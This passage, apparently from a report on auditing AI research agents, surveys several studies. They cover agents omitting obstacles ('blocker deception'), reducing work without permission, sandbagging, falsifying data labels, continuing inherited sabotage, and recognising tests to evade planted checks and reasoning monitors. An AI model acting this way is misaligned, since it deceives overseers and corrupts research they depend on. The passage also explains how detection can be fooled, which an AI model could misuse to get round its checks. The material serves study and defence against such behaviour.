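The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the submissions, and grading them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. Checking the submissions therefore took about a thirtieth as long as producing them. If machine time is the right measure of effort, this comes close to what Rasheed and colleagues ask of an auditable system.

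The same kind of checking works on papers written by people. Lee and colleagues write that they drew a sample from 105 submissions, and later that only GPT-5.6-Sol had submissions that passed the integrity check. Their main results contradict both statements. Seven agents would have produced 105 submissions, so these sentences are probably left over from a draft written before the last two agents were added. Agents that revise a paper many times can also leave outdated sentences in it.

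When a program can rescore the submitted code, an auditor can test the reported numbers more directly. One team audited 75 papers on such tasks, 15 from an automated research system it had built and 15 from each of four others. It checked whether rerunning the scoring reproduced the reported score, whether the code broke the task's rules, whether the cited papers existed, and whether the described method matched the code.

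| Check | Four other systems | The team's own system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score confirmed | 30 of 48 | 12 of 12 |
| Code broke the rules | 11 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Cited paper not found | 66 of 778 | 0 of 337 |
| Method matched the code | 25 of 60 | 14 of 15 |

The comparison favours the team's own system, which they designed around this kind of check. The team also had to adapt the other systems to tasks they weren't designed for, and this caused most of the rule violations.

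One paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment in which the agent had removed part of the method. The AI model that wrote the paper had received results from every stage of the work and used the best one. A reviewer who searched the logs for 25.39 would have found it, so only a link from the reported score to the run that produced it would have exposed the mistake.

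In another paper, the method section described a fast algorithm for estimating costs, but the code didn't contain it and ran the full simulation every time. A re-run alone would not have revealed this mismatch, because the reported score was within about 3% of the score from the new run.

### Finding what the report leaves out

A reviewer who checks only the claims in a report can't find omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to check. To find them, she has to start from the plan and look for each requirement in the records and then in the report.

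Agents often check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the traces behind 64 submissions and found this problem in 58. The agents treated a narrow check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two sizes. The launch script included them at only one size, so four planned runs never started. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it printed "41/41" despite the four missing runs. The agent relied on this result in later reviews and never noticed the gap.

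The log in this case was complete and accurate, since all 41 runs had finished. A reviewer could find the missing four only by comparing the runs with the plan, so someone other than the agent should keep a copy of the plan.

In 21 of the 64 submissions, agents reduced the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In 34, they recognised that they had not met a requirement but reported this as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure of research because the agents could have kept trying, but the resulting paper may still tell readers what went wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method missed a target and did worse on three other materials, then wrote its paper around those results.

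*From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that reviews each proposal, code change and summary before an agent can use it in the next step. One AI checker compares the document with the evidence and lists any conflicts. A second checker looks for omissions. It gets only the task and a description of the next step, and lists the information that step will need. The system compares this list with the document and tells the agent what is missing. Fable 5's checking program failed because it took its list from the work it was supposed to check. The second checker can't do this because it never sees the document.

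The Kuaishou checks raised the completeness of the agents' code from 92% to 97%, but its agreement with the proposal only from 50% to 52%. The same AI model, GLM-5.2, wrote the documents and checked them, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that separate sessions of one model may miss the same errors. Comparing the method with the code therefore requires a different checker, or at least a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as counting the examples the job read.

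A report may also omit obstacles the agent met. Suppose one of the files in D was damaged, and the agent trained on the rest without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". It reports that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

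OpenAI was testing its own models, but it had little reason to exaggerate a result that made them look worse than their predecessor. The real rate could be higher than in the tests, because an agent that recognises a test may report obstacles more fully than it does in ordinary work. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

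Telling the agent to mention obstacles takes little effort and is worth doing, but a reviewer can't tell from the report whether the agent did so. She can search the trace for failed commands, missing files and error messages, then check whether the report mentions each serious one. Most errors in a trace are harmless, such as a typing mistake that the agent fixed a minute later. The serious ones are those after which the agent changed the data, the method or the number of runs.

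### Is a missing record a mismatch?

When a reviewer can't find the run behind a reported number, the agent may have invented the number, or someone may have deleted the run's file to save space. Treating every missing run as a false claim would be unfair to agents that were only careless, but ignoring missing runs would let an agent hide false claims by keeping poor records.

Wang and colleagues studied this problem with XCIENTIST, a research system they built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The system keeps the passages that inspired each idea, a history of each part of the design, and a written contract stating which comparisons a claim requires. They audited its work on three projects: a memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve physics equations. They did the same for three other research systems.

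The audit checked up to three things for each claim: whether the cited papers support the idea behind the design, whether the agent ran the method described in the report, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. Each check produced one record. The first audit had a fixed budget, and an AI model with web access later searched for more evidence on the records that the first audit could not settle.

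| System | Records | Contradicted at first | Unverifiable at first | Of these, later contradicted | Later supported | Still unverifiable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 | 39 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 | 46 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 | 28 | 7 |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 22 | 3 |

The study's headline measure counts both contradicted and unverifiable records as failures. On this measure, 51% of EvoScientist's records failed the first audit. However, the further search supported 39 of its 56 unverifiable records and contradicted eight. Reading the 51% as a rate of false claims would therefore be a serious mistake, and Wang and colleagues rightly also report the contradicted and unverifiable counts separately.

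Missing evidence is still a warning sign. Across the three other systems, the first audit settled 172 claims and contradicted 14 of them (8%). Another 172 were unverifiable, but the further search settled 147 of these and contradicted 34 (23%). Among the claims that were eventually settled, those without accessible evidence in the first audit were nearly three times as likely to be wrong as the others. The change of method between the two audits may explain part of the difference, but a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with claims that lack accessible evidence.

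The labels are uncertain. Human reviewers checked 20 selected records and kept 14 of the labels. They changed five from unverifiable to supported after finding more evidence, and one from contradicted to supported after clarifying what the agent had claimed about a paper. All six changes favoured the research systems, so the automated audit may have been too harsh.

XCIENTIST's low rates also come from an audit by its own makers, who built it to keep the records that the audit looks for. XCIENTIST supplied three times as many records as any other system, which can affect the rates. If a report contains one false claim, the error rate is 10% when the text is split into 10 claims and 2.5% when it is split into 40. Auditors who compare systems should therefore split all the reports by the same rule, preferably without knowing which system wrote them.

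### Conclusions wider than the test

A conclusion can claim too much even if every number behind it is correct. XCIENTIST's memory system raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens than the system it started from. These results support a claim about the whole system. However, the agent had made several changes, including to how the memory stored and selected notes, and nobody ran a test with each part removed, so a claim that one of the untested parts caused the gain would have no evidence behind it.

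Averages can also hide a limit. In the physics project, the final network had the lowest error on two of three problems, and its average rank improved from 6.33 for the first version to 2.33. On the third problem, its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method. It would therefore be false to report that the network is better at solving these equations, even though it is better on average. A reviewer needs the result for each problem as well as the average to catch such a claim.

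The Kuaishou system tries to limit the scope of each conclusion before anyone reuses it. Its agents adapt published methods to the company's recommendation models, often over many rounds of experiments. After the last round, the system groups the experiments that tested the same change. An experiment counts only if the code made the intended change, the run finished, the comparison followed the rules, and the adapted method kept the original paper's main idea. The system then assesses whether the change caused the result, and under what conditions.

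The system accepted eight of 14 candidate claims as repairs, meaning changes that fixed a specific problem. It accepted one as a guard, a warning based on a repeated failure, and withheld the other five. The evidence for one repair was that removing a scaling step just before the model's final prediction cut the model's score from 0.6526 to 0.5433, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The accepted claim covers a scaling step only in that position. One withheld claim concerned a smaller starting value for some weights, which hardly changed the score and did not fix the intended problem.

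All 34 files cited in the accepted claims matched their stored hashes, but the system could still have misinterpreted them. Zhuang and colleagues therefore tried eight changes from earlier projects in new ones. Of the five that a reviewer who didn't know the results had judged suitable, three helped, one made no real difference, and one did harm. With one run for each comparison, these results are weak evidence about how often such claims carry over, but they are a good reason to keep the original conditions with each claim.

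In long projects, a report can also pair code from one round with a score from another. In adaptations of methods from 30 papers, the final round scored below an earlier best for 22 methods, because later changes had undone some of the gain. An agent that described its final code but quoted its best score would then attribute the score to the wrong method, even though the records would contain both.

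### A well-documented claim can still be wrong

Claim-level checking compares a report with the records, so it can't reveal a fault in the test itself. In the audit of 75 papers, one task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. The scoring program checked the number of rows and total characters, but not whether each value stayed in its column. Three systems, including the auditors' own, raised their scores by moving values between columns, which ruins the table. One of the papers passed the score check because its number matched the scoring program's output. Panels of five AI judges looked for broken rules, but a majority flagged only one of the three.

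A bad answer key is harder to notice because the agent has done nothing unusual. Suppose the key is wrong for 40 of the 1,000 chemistry questions, and D comes from the same source and contains the same mistakes. Training on D could teach the model to give those wrong answers, and the scoring script would mark them correct. This could account for up to 40 extra marks, more than the gain of 34. The run record, code, individual answers and report would all agree.

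To check for this, the reviewer can read the questions that B got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. There must be at least 34, and someone who knows chemistry could go through them in an afternoon. If the new answers are correct, the model has probably learned some chemistry. If many are wrong in the same way as the key, the reviewer should correct the key and score both models again.

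## How would a reviewer notice an agent holding back?

A report can be accurate in every detail and still describe work that the agent deliberately did badly. In the sandbagging version of the invented case, the 61.4% is genuine and a re-run would confirm it, but the agent could have reached 66%. If the plan allowed learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and the agent chose 0.00001, its settings would also match the plan.

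An agent that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may leave nothing suspicious in the records, whereas a shortcut leaves something that shouldn't be there, such as test questions in a training file. The best evidence of sandbagging would be a better model that the agent could have trained but didn't. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that people can measure sandbagging only against what a model is able to do, which they may not know. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* (Ward et al., 2025) found that AI monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code in AI research tasks but seemed to have more trouble with sandbagging.

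### Ordinary reasons for a poor result

Most poor results have an innocent cause, and a reviewer can test for the common ones.

| Explanation | What the reviewer can try | What she would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Other tasks that need the same skill | The agent does badly on those too |
| Bad luck | The same settings with new seeds | A clearly higher average |
| Short budget | The same recipe with more GPU-hours | A score that keeps rising |
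| Giving up early | A reminder to continue | Unused budget, then a better result |

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the shortfall of 4.6 points is almost six times the 0.8-point standard deviation between seeds. A reviewer will have the most trouble ruling out inability, since the agent may not know that a higher learning rate would work better.

Giving up early is common, and the failed attempts in *RECLAIM* left most of their computing time unused. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw a more extreme form in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Working without a user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often declared a research task finished without attempting it. Some started work after two or three reminders. The institute treats these cases as refusals,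 and in many of its scenarios the models openly objected to the research. An open refusal is not sandbagging, because the agent isn't pretending to try.

A sandbagging agent might also do better after a reminder, so the last test in the table can't distinguish sandbagging from the explanation it checks. Even if the reviewer rules out all four explanations, the cause may still be something they haven't thought of, such as a bug.

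### What could the agent have achieved?

To find a shortfall, the reviewer needs an estimate of what the agent could have done, and one source is the agent's own record. Suppose that on similar fine-tuning tasks the agent adds 8 points to the base model's score on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between tasks. The 3.4 points it added here are then 1.8 standard deviations below its average, and about 3% of attempts made with full effort would fall that low.

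If an agent rarely holds back, most alarms will be false even at a 3% false-alarm rate. For example, if it holds back on one task in 200 and the check always catches it, the reviewer will get about six false alarms for each real one. The check also fails if the agent has held back on all the earlier tasks, because the agent's average will then be low too.

Another estimate is a forecast from smaller runs. Suppose someone trains B on 625, 1,250 and 2,500 examples from D and gets 60%, 62% and 64%. Each doubling of the data adds 2 points, so the forecast for all 5,000 examples is 66%. A forecast one step beyond three noisy scores is itself noisy. The standard error of the gap between the forecast and a new run is

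$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2^2}{2}}\approx 1.83\,\sigma,$$

or about 1.5 points when $\sigma$ is 0.8. The actual score of 61.4% is 4.6 points below the forecast, a little over three standard errors, and noise between seeds would produce such a shortfall less than once in a thousand forecasts.

The larger risk is that the straight-line forecast is wrong. Gains from extra data often level off, and settings that suit a small run may not suit a large one. A reviewer who has checked similar forecasts against finished runs will know how often they are wrong. Someone other than the agent should also do the small runs, because the agent could hold back on those too.

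The most direct check is to give the same task, data and budget to another person or a different AI model. If the second attempt reaches 66%, the reviewer has a better result than the first agent produced. The check uses up to another 10 GPU-hours, and it can mislead her about the first agent, because equally skilled agents can score differently by chance. If five other agents of equal skill try the task, the original agent will come last one time in six. A model from a different developer is a better choice for the second attempt, because two versions of one model may lack the same knowledge or hold back on the same kinds of task.

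### Forty trials against four

When an agent compares two methods, the reviewer can also look at how much effort it spent on each. Suppose it gives method X 40 tuning trials and its rival, Y, only four, then reports the best score for each. If the methods are equally good and the scores vary only by luck, the best-of-$n$ calculation gives X an average lead of

$$(c_{40}-c_4)\,\sigma=(2.16-1.03)\times 0.8\approx 0.9\text{ points},$$

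or about 1.1 standard deviations. X is also very likely to win. All 44 trials have the same chance of producing the top score, and 40 of them belong to X, so X comes out ahead 40 times in 44, or 91% of the time.

Real tuning trials differ in their settings as well as their seeds, so their scores usually vary more. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same imbalance would give X an average lead of 2.3 points.

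If method X had 40 trials and method Y had only four, a reviewer can often correct for the difference without any new training. She takes random groups of four from X's 40 recorded scores, averages the best score from each group, and compares that average with Y's best score. If each trial built on the ones before it, she should instead compare X's first four trials with Y's four. If X's lead disappears, the experiment gave no good reason to prefer X. If the choice matters, she can ask for another 36 trials of Y.

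The trial count is reliable if the platform logged every trial. Trials may differ in length, so the reviewer should compare GPU-hours too. An imbalance means the comparison was unfair, but it is poor evidence of intent because most unfair comparisons have nothing to do with sandbagging. Researchers often tune their own method harder than its rivals, and a well-known rival may come with published settings that need little tuning.

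### A team that went looking for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people can detect a model that is holding back. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three were honest, though two of them had harmless quirks such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were holding back, and could compare each one with a smaller model it knew to be honest.

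In the first phase, the second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring activity inside the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and considered just one model fit for release, which was one of the two sandbaggers.

The false alarms show how comparisons can make honest models look suspicious. One honest model was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team thought it was 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better. At tic-tac-toe, the small reference model won or drew 97% of its games, which made larger honest models look as if they were losing on purpose. An AI agent that read the transcripts found a score of 49.9% suspicious because it was close to half.

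In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Fine-tuning one sandbagger on a single correct worked example raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it. Later analysis showed that this method would have exposed the other sandbagger too, but the team ran out of time to try it on the relevant test. The same training raised an honest model's score by 10 points on a science test, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The team got two of the five right in the end.

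This was a hard version of the problem, because the first team trained its models specifically to defeat detection. In an easier trial game, the second team caught one of two sandbaggers and suspected no honest models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result with models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A person working with an AI auditing agent caught all three and flagged neither of two honest ones. But the sandbagging game was easier than real research in one respect, because its tests had clear right answers, which research usually lacks.

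Reviewers can't rely only on asking a model whether it sandbags. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion weights wrongly answered yes to three of 11 questions about sandbagging, such as whether its makers had trained it to underperform on certain tests. A smaller Llama model gave six false confessions.

### Known-answer tasks

A reviewer can also mix tasks with a known good result into an agent's queue. One might be a fine-tuning job from last year on which an engineer reached 66% with the same budget as the agent. The reviewer knows that at least this result was possible, and she can estimate her error rates in advance.

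Suppose a reviewer plants 20 tasks with known results among the agent's work, and an honest agent matches the known result on 90% of such tasks. The reviewer investigates if the agent succeeds on 14 or fewer. An honest agent will do that badly about 1% of the time. An agent that holds back on a random quarter of its tasks will succeed on about 68%, and the reviewer will investigate it about two times in three. The reviewer will investigate less often if the agent can recognise planted tasks and does its best on them.

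| Share of planted tasks the agent recognises | Chance that the reviewer investigates |
|---|---:|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 24% |
| All | 1% |

If the agent recognises them all, the check is worthless, because the reviewer investigates no more often than she would with an honest agent.

Current models often suspect they are being tested. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36% of their research scenarios when it could reason first, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17%. Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, according to its system card, Anthropic's document on the model's testing and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.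 These rates could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

How easily a model can recognise a planted task depends largely on where the task comes from. Souly and colleagues summarised real coding jobs from their institute, had models do similar jobs in a simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models found scenarios about sabotaging safety research much easier to spot, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. A reviewer should therefore take planted tasks from ordinary finished work and keep the same tools, file names and style of instruction. She also has to remove the old results and make sure nobody has published them.

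Disguising a test is harder in safety research, where sandbagging could do the most damage, because even a realistic task on that subject may look like a test. Souly and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to recognize tests matters less if the real work looks the same. An agent that suspects a test whenever it sees such a task will also suspect one during real work, and may behave the same way in both.

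Multiple-choice questions allow one more check. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists use this to detect patients faking memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score that isn't below chance doesn't show that a model was trying. The check is also little use against an agent that does fairly good work when it could do better.

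### Do models hold back when nobody tells them to?

AISI has looked for models that sabotage safety research on their own initiative, which could include doing deliberately poor work. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI grader flagged a few sessions, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one.

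UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* summarises a larger set of tests that Kirk and colleagues reported in 2026. Four newer Claude models worked as research agents in 297 scenarios inside a simulated AI company, and none started to sabotage the work. If each scenario is an independent trial, zero cases in 297 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an agent that runs a hundred experiments a night could spoil at least one on most nights. All four models could also distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

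The institute also gave the models sessions in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with what it told the user. Agents often take over one another's work, so a reviewer can't assume that a new agent will correct a problem it inherits.

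Apollo Research found behavior closer to spontaneous sabotage. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained that inaccurate data would do harm. Falsifying data is worse than holding back, and a reviewer could catch it by checking the labels. But Sol's rate is a reason not to assume that models always do honest work on subjects like this. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates are weak evidence about its alignment, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days.

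Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging in its own models, and writes in a report covering Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found none. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts of Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to sandbag without ever writing about it, but Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, but that some have shown signs of covert underperformance. These findings suggest that today's agents rarely sandbag, though the methods used would probably miss some cases.

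### Can the records show intent?

Arguably, full records are enough to infer intent. If the trace shows that the agent found on a small sample that a learning rate of 0.00005 did much better than 0.00001, then used 0.00001 for the full run without giving a reason, ignorance no longer explains the choice. A pattern across many tasks can be even stronger evidence. If an agent falls short on 12 of 20 safety projects and on none of 20 similar product projects, luck is a very poor explanation.

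Signs in a transcript that a model meant to underperform can justify a finding of sandbagging, but a reviewer can't count on having them. *Propensities Please* counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another AI model, reading the whole transcript, finds that the model gave it deliberately. This avoids blaming a model for honest mistakes, but it works only if the transcript shows some sign of that intent. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that a model's actions alone can't conclusively separate deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability.

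OpenAI tested how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It told models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which saw the full record of each session, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

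These tests show that clean reasoning is weak evidence of full effort, though not that Astra sandbags by choice, since it was following instructions. Anyone who knew its normal score would have noticed the shortfall without reading the reasoning, because a drop of 16 points on 400 questions is more than five standard errors.

A reviewer can act on an unexplained shortfall without deciding whether it was intentional. If the forecast was 66% and the agent got 61.4%, she can refuse to treat the result as evidence that D is a weak dataset, and give the task to someone else. The second attempt is useful whether the first agent was unlucky, unskilled or holding back. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train models on correct examples as a precaution, because this training restored the sandbaggers' performance even though it couldn't reliably identify them.

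The agent's intent still affects what should happen next. If the agent lacked skill, better instructions may be enough, and its other results are probably as reliable as before. If it held back on purpose, someone has to recheck its earlier work, starting with the projects that safety decisions relied on. The reviewer can match the response to the evidence, asking for a second attempt after one shortfall and checking more of the agent's work after a pattern of them.

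She can't do any of this unless she notices the shortfall, and much safety work has no score to compare with a forecast. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that a person or a weaker model usually judges such work without an answer key. Suppose an agent searches a program for security flaws and reports six. The reviewer doesn't know whether there were six or 60. If a second, independent search also finds six flaws, and four of them are the same, a standard estimate of the total is $6\times6/4=9$. The two searches found eight different flaws, so about one is still missing. The estimate assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find. If some are too hard for the second searcher to find, the true total will be higher than the estimate, and the reviewer may not learn that the first agent left them out.

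## How well do human and AI reviewers find problems in the records?

Records help only if a reviewer notices the problems in them, and a long project can produce more logs and code than anyone has time to read. Several studies have measured how well people and AI models find such problems, mostly by giving them research with known faults.

### Two AI scientists and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. They gave the systems a made-up task so that the task could not have been in the models' training data. Each example in the task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles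 and its fourth shape is red.

To see whether the systems favoured easy benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets, each with a score to beat, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list more than 80% of the time, however hard they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it was given no scores. Giving it the scores raised the easiest level's share of its choices from 18% to 47%.

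Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by making some of the test answers wrong. If a random 20% are wrong, a method that hasn't trained on the test set should not average above 80%. Neither system clearly trained on the test set, but both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without mentioning it in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, which should have been impossible with the data it was given.

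Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 could also choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which gave higher scores on the test data. Neither system consistently picked the higher-scoring one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported something else instead.

The systems failed most clearly in choosing which result to report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from a project, ranked them by their training and validation scores, and reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test score. This should make no difference to a system that ignores test scores. But Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. Both systems use a language model to score the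 candidates and include the test results in its input. Their design therefore lets test scores influence the choice, whether or not their developers intended this.

Both systems date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. However, the experiments supplied faulty research for testing an auditor.

### What the AI auditor could see

The auditor in this study was a language model, not a person, and it worked from written rules describing the signs of each failing. Half of the projects it judged were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it read only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. This makes sense, because a reader of the paper can't see the results that the system left out.

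An earlier version of the study, which covered four failings, reported 51.4% and 74.0%. The later version used different test cases and added a fifth failing (cutting or replacing a dataset without disclosing it), so the rise from 74.0% to 81.5% doesn't show that the auditor got better. In both versions, the auditor did much better with the full records than with the paper alone, which was almost useless.

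The earlier version also reports that, with full records, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. It was most accurate on data leakage, at 80%, and least accurate on selective reporting, at 70%. Neither system had produced any leaks, so Luo and colleagues planted them all by editing the code and logs. Planted leaks may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor was also told which failing to look for. Luo and colleagues warn that it may do worse on subtler problems or on ones that nobody has written a rule for.

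The study shows how much full records help an AI model, but no human reviewers judged the same projects. People might benefit less because they can't read thousands of log lines in a few minutes, or they might benefit more because they may recognise problems that the rules don't cover.

### Audit agents and the people who use them

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a snapshot of its code, data and notes at every step. A separate AI system, called an audit agent, works from these snapshots and takes no part in the research. A scientist can ask it why the research agent ran an analysis, what evidence supports a claim, or whether re-running the code gives the same result. It makes sense to give an audit agent read-only access to the original records and have it re-run code on a copy.

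To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and changed 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored the agents with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that were correct. An agent using GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. A score as low as 0.268 means the agent missed most of the false claims.

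Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems, even though those records also contained the evidence. One report was altered to say that 58.7% of the data included a certain measurement, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file that held the true figure. Another report was altered to remove a warning that the researchers had used the same validation set to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. Links from claims to evidence would have helped in both cases.

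The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because every altered claim contradicted something in the records and an auditor could find it by looking up the right number. A real experiment may have a flaw, such as a badly chosen baseline, that doesn't contradict anything in the records.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the snapshots and an audit agent. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

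That is 14 times as many, but the ratio is very uncertain because the four reviewers without an audit agent found only one inserted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The reviewers with the audit agent also had fuller records, which may have helped as much as the agent did. The reviewers who had only the paper and the code still did badly, and many reviewers of published research get no more than that.

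One reviewer's audit agent also found a real problem. The research agent had downloaded held-out test data, and the audit agent identified the round of work in which this happened. The researchers went back to the snapshot from before that round, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

Judging a whole project is harder than finding false statements in a paper. A common measure of such judgements is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors who had the full records and 90 minutes scored 0.59 at telling sabotaged research from honest research, which is not significantly better than chance.

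### Honest records of poor research

Research can also be bad without containing any false statement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which the reviewers have spent months on the same question as the agent. For each of two unpublished papers, its authors gave their research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't look up their findings because they weren't public. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to graphics processors. The authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

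The expert graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could work. The expert who graded this paper called the reasoning "a huge leap".

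Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. A reviewer who only checked the papers against the records would have found little wrong with the papers.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft through 15 rounds of revision, but it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents also cited a more lenient outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers deserved rejection, a program that rejected everything would also have been correct, so it is unclear how good any of these AI reviewers were.

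The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Some of them also co-wrote the study. The larger obstacle is time. This kind of review takes an expert days, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and no laboratory could review every project an agent finishes this way.

### If only 1% of projects are bad

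In the study by Luo and colleagues, half of the projects were faulty, which makes an auditor look much more useful than it would be if faults were rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's projects are seriously faulty, and a review catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the review would flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 8 of the 107 flags, or about 7.5%, would be correct.

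In general, if a share $p$ of projects are bad, and the review catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

The table gives this chance for three reviews. The second column uses the error rates from the earlier version of the study by Luo and colleagues.

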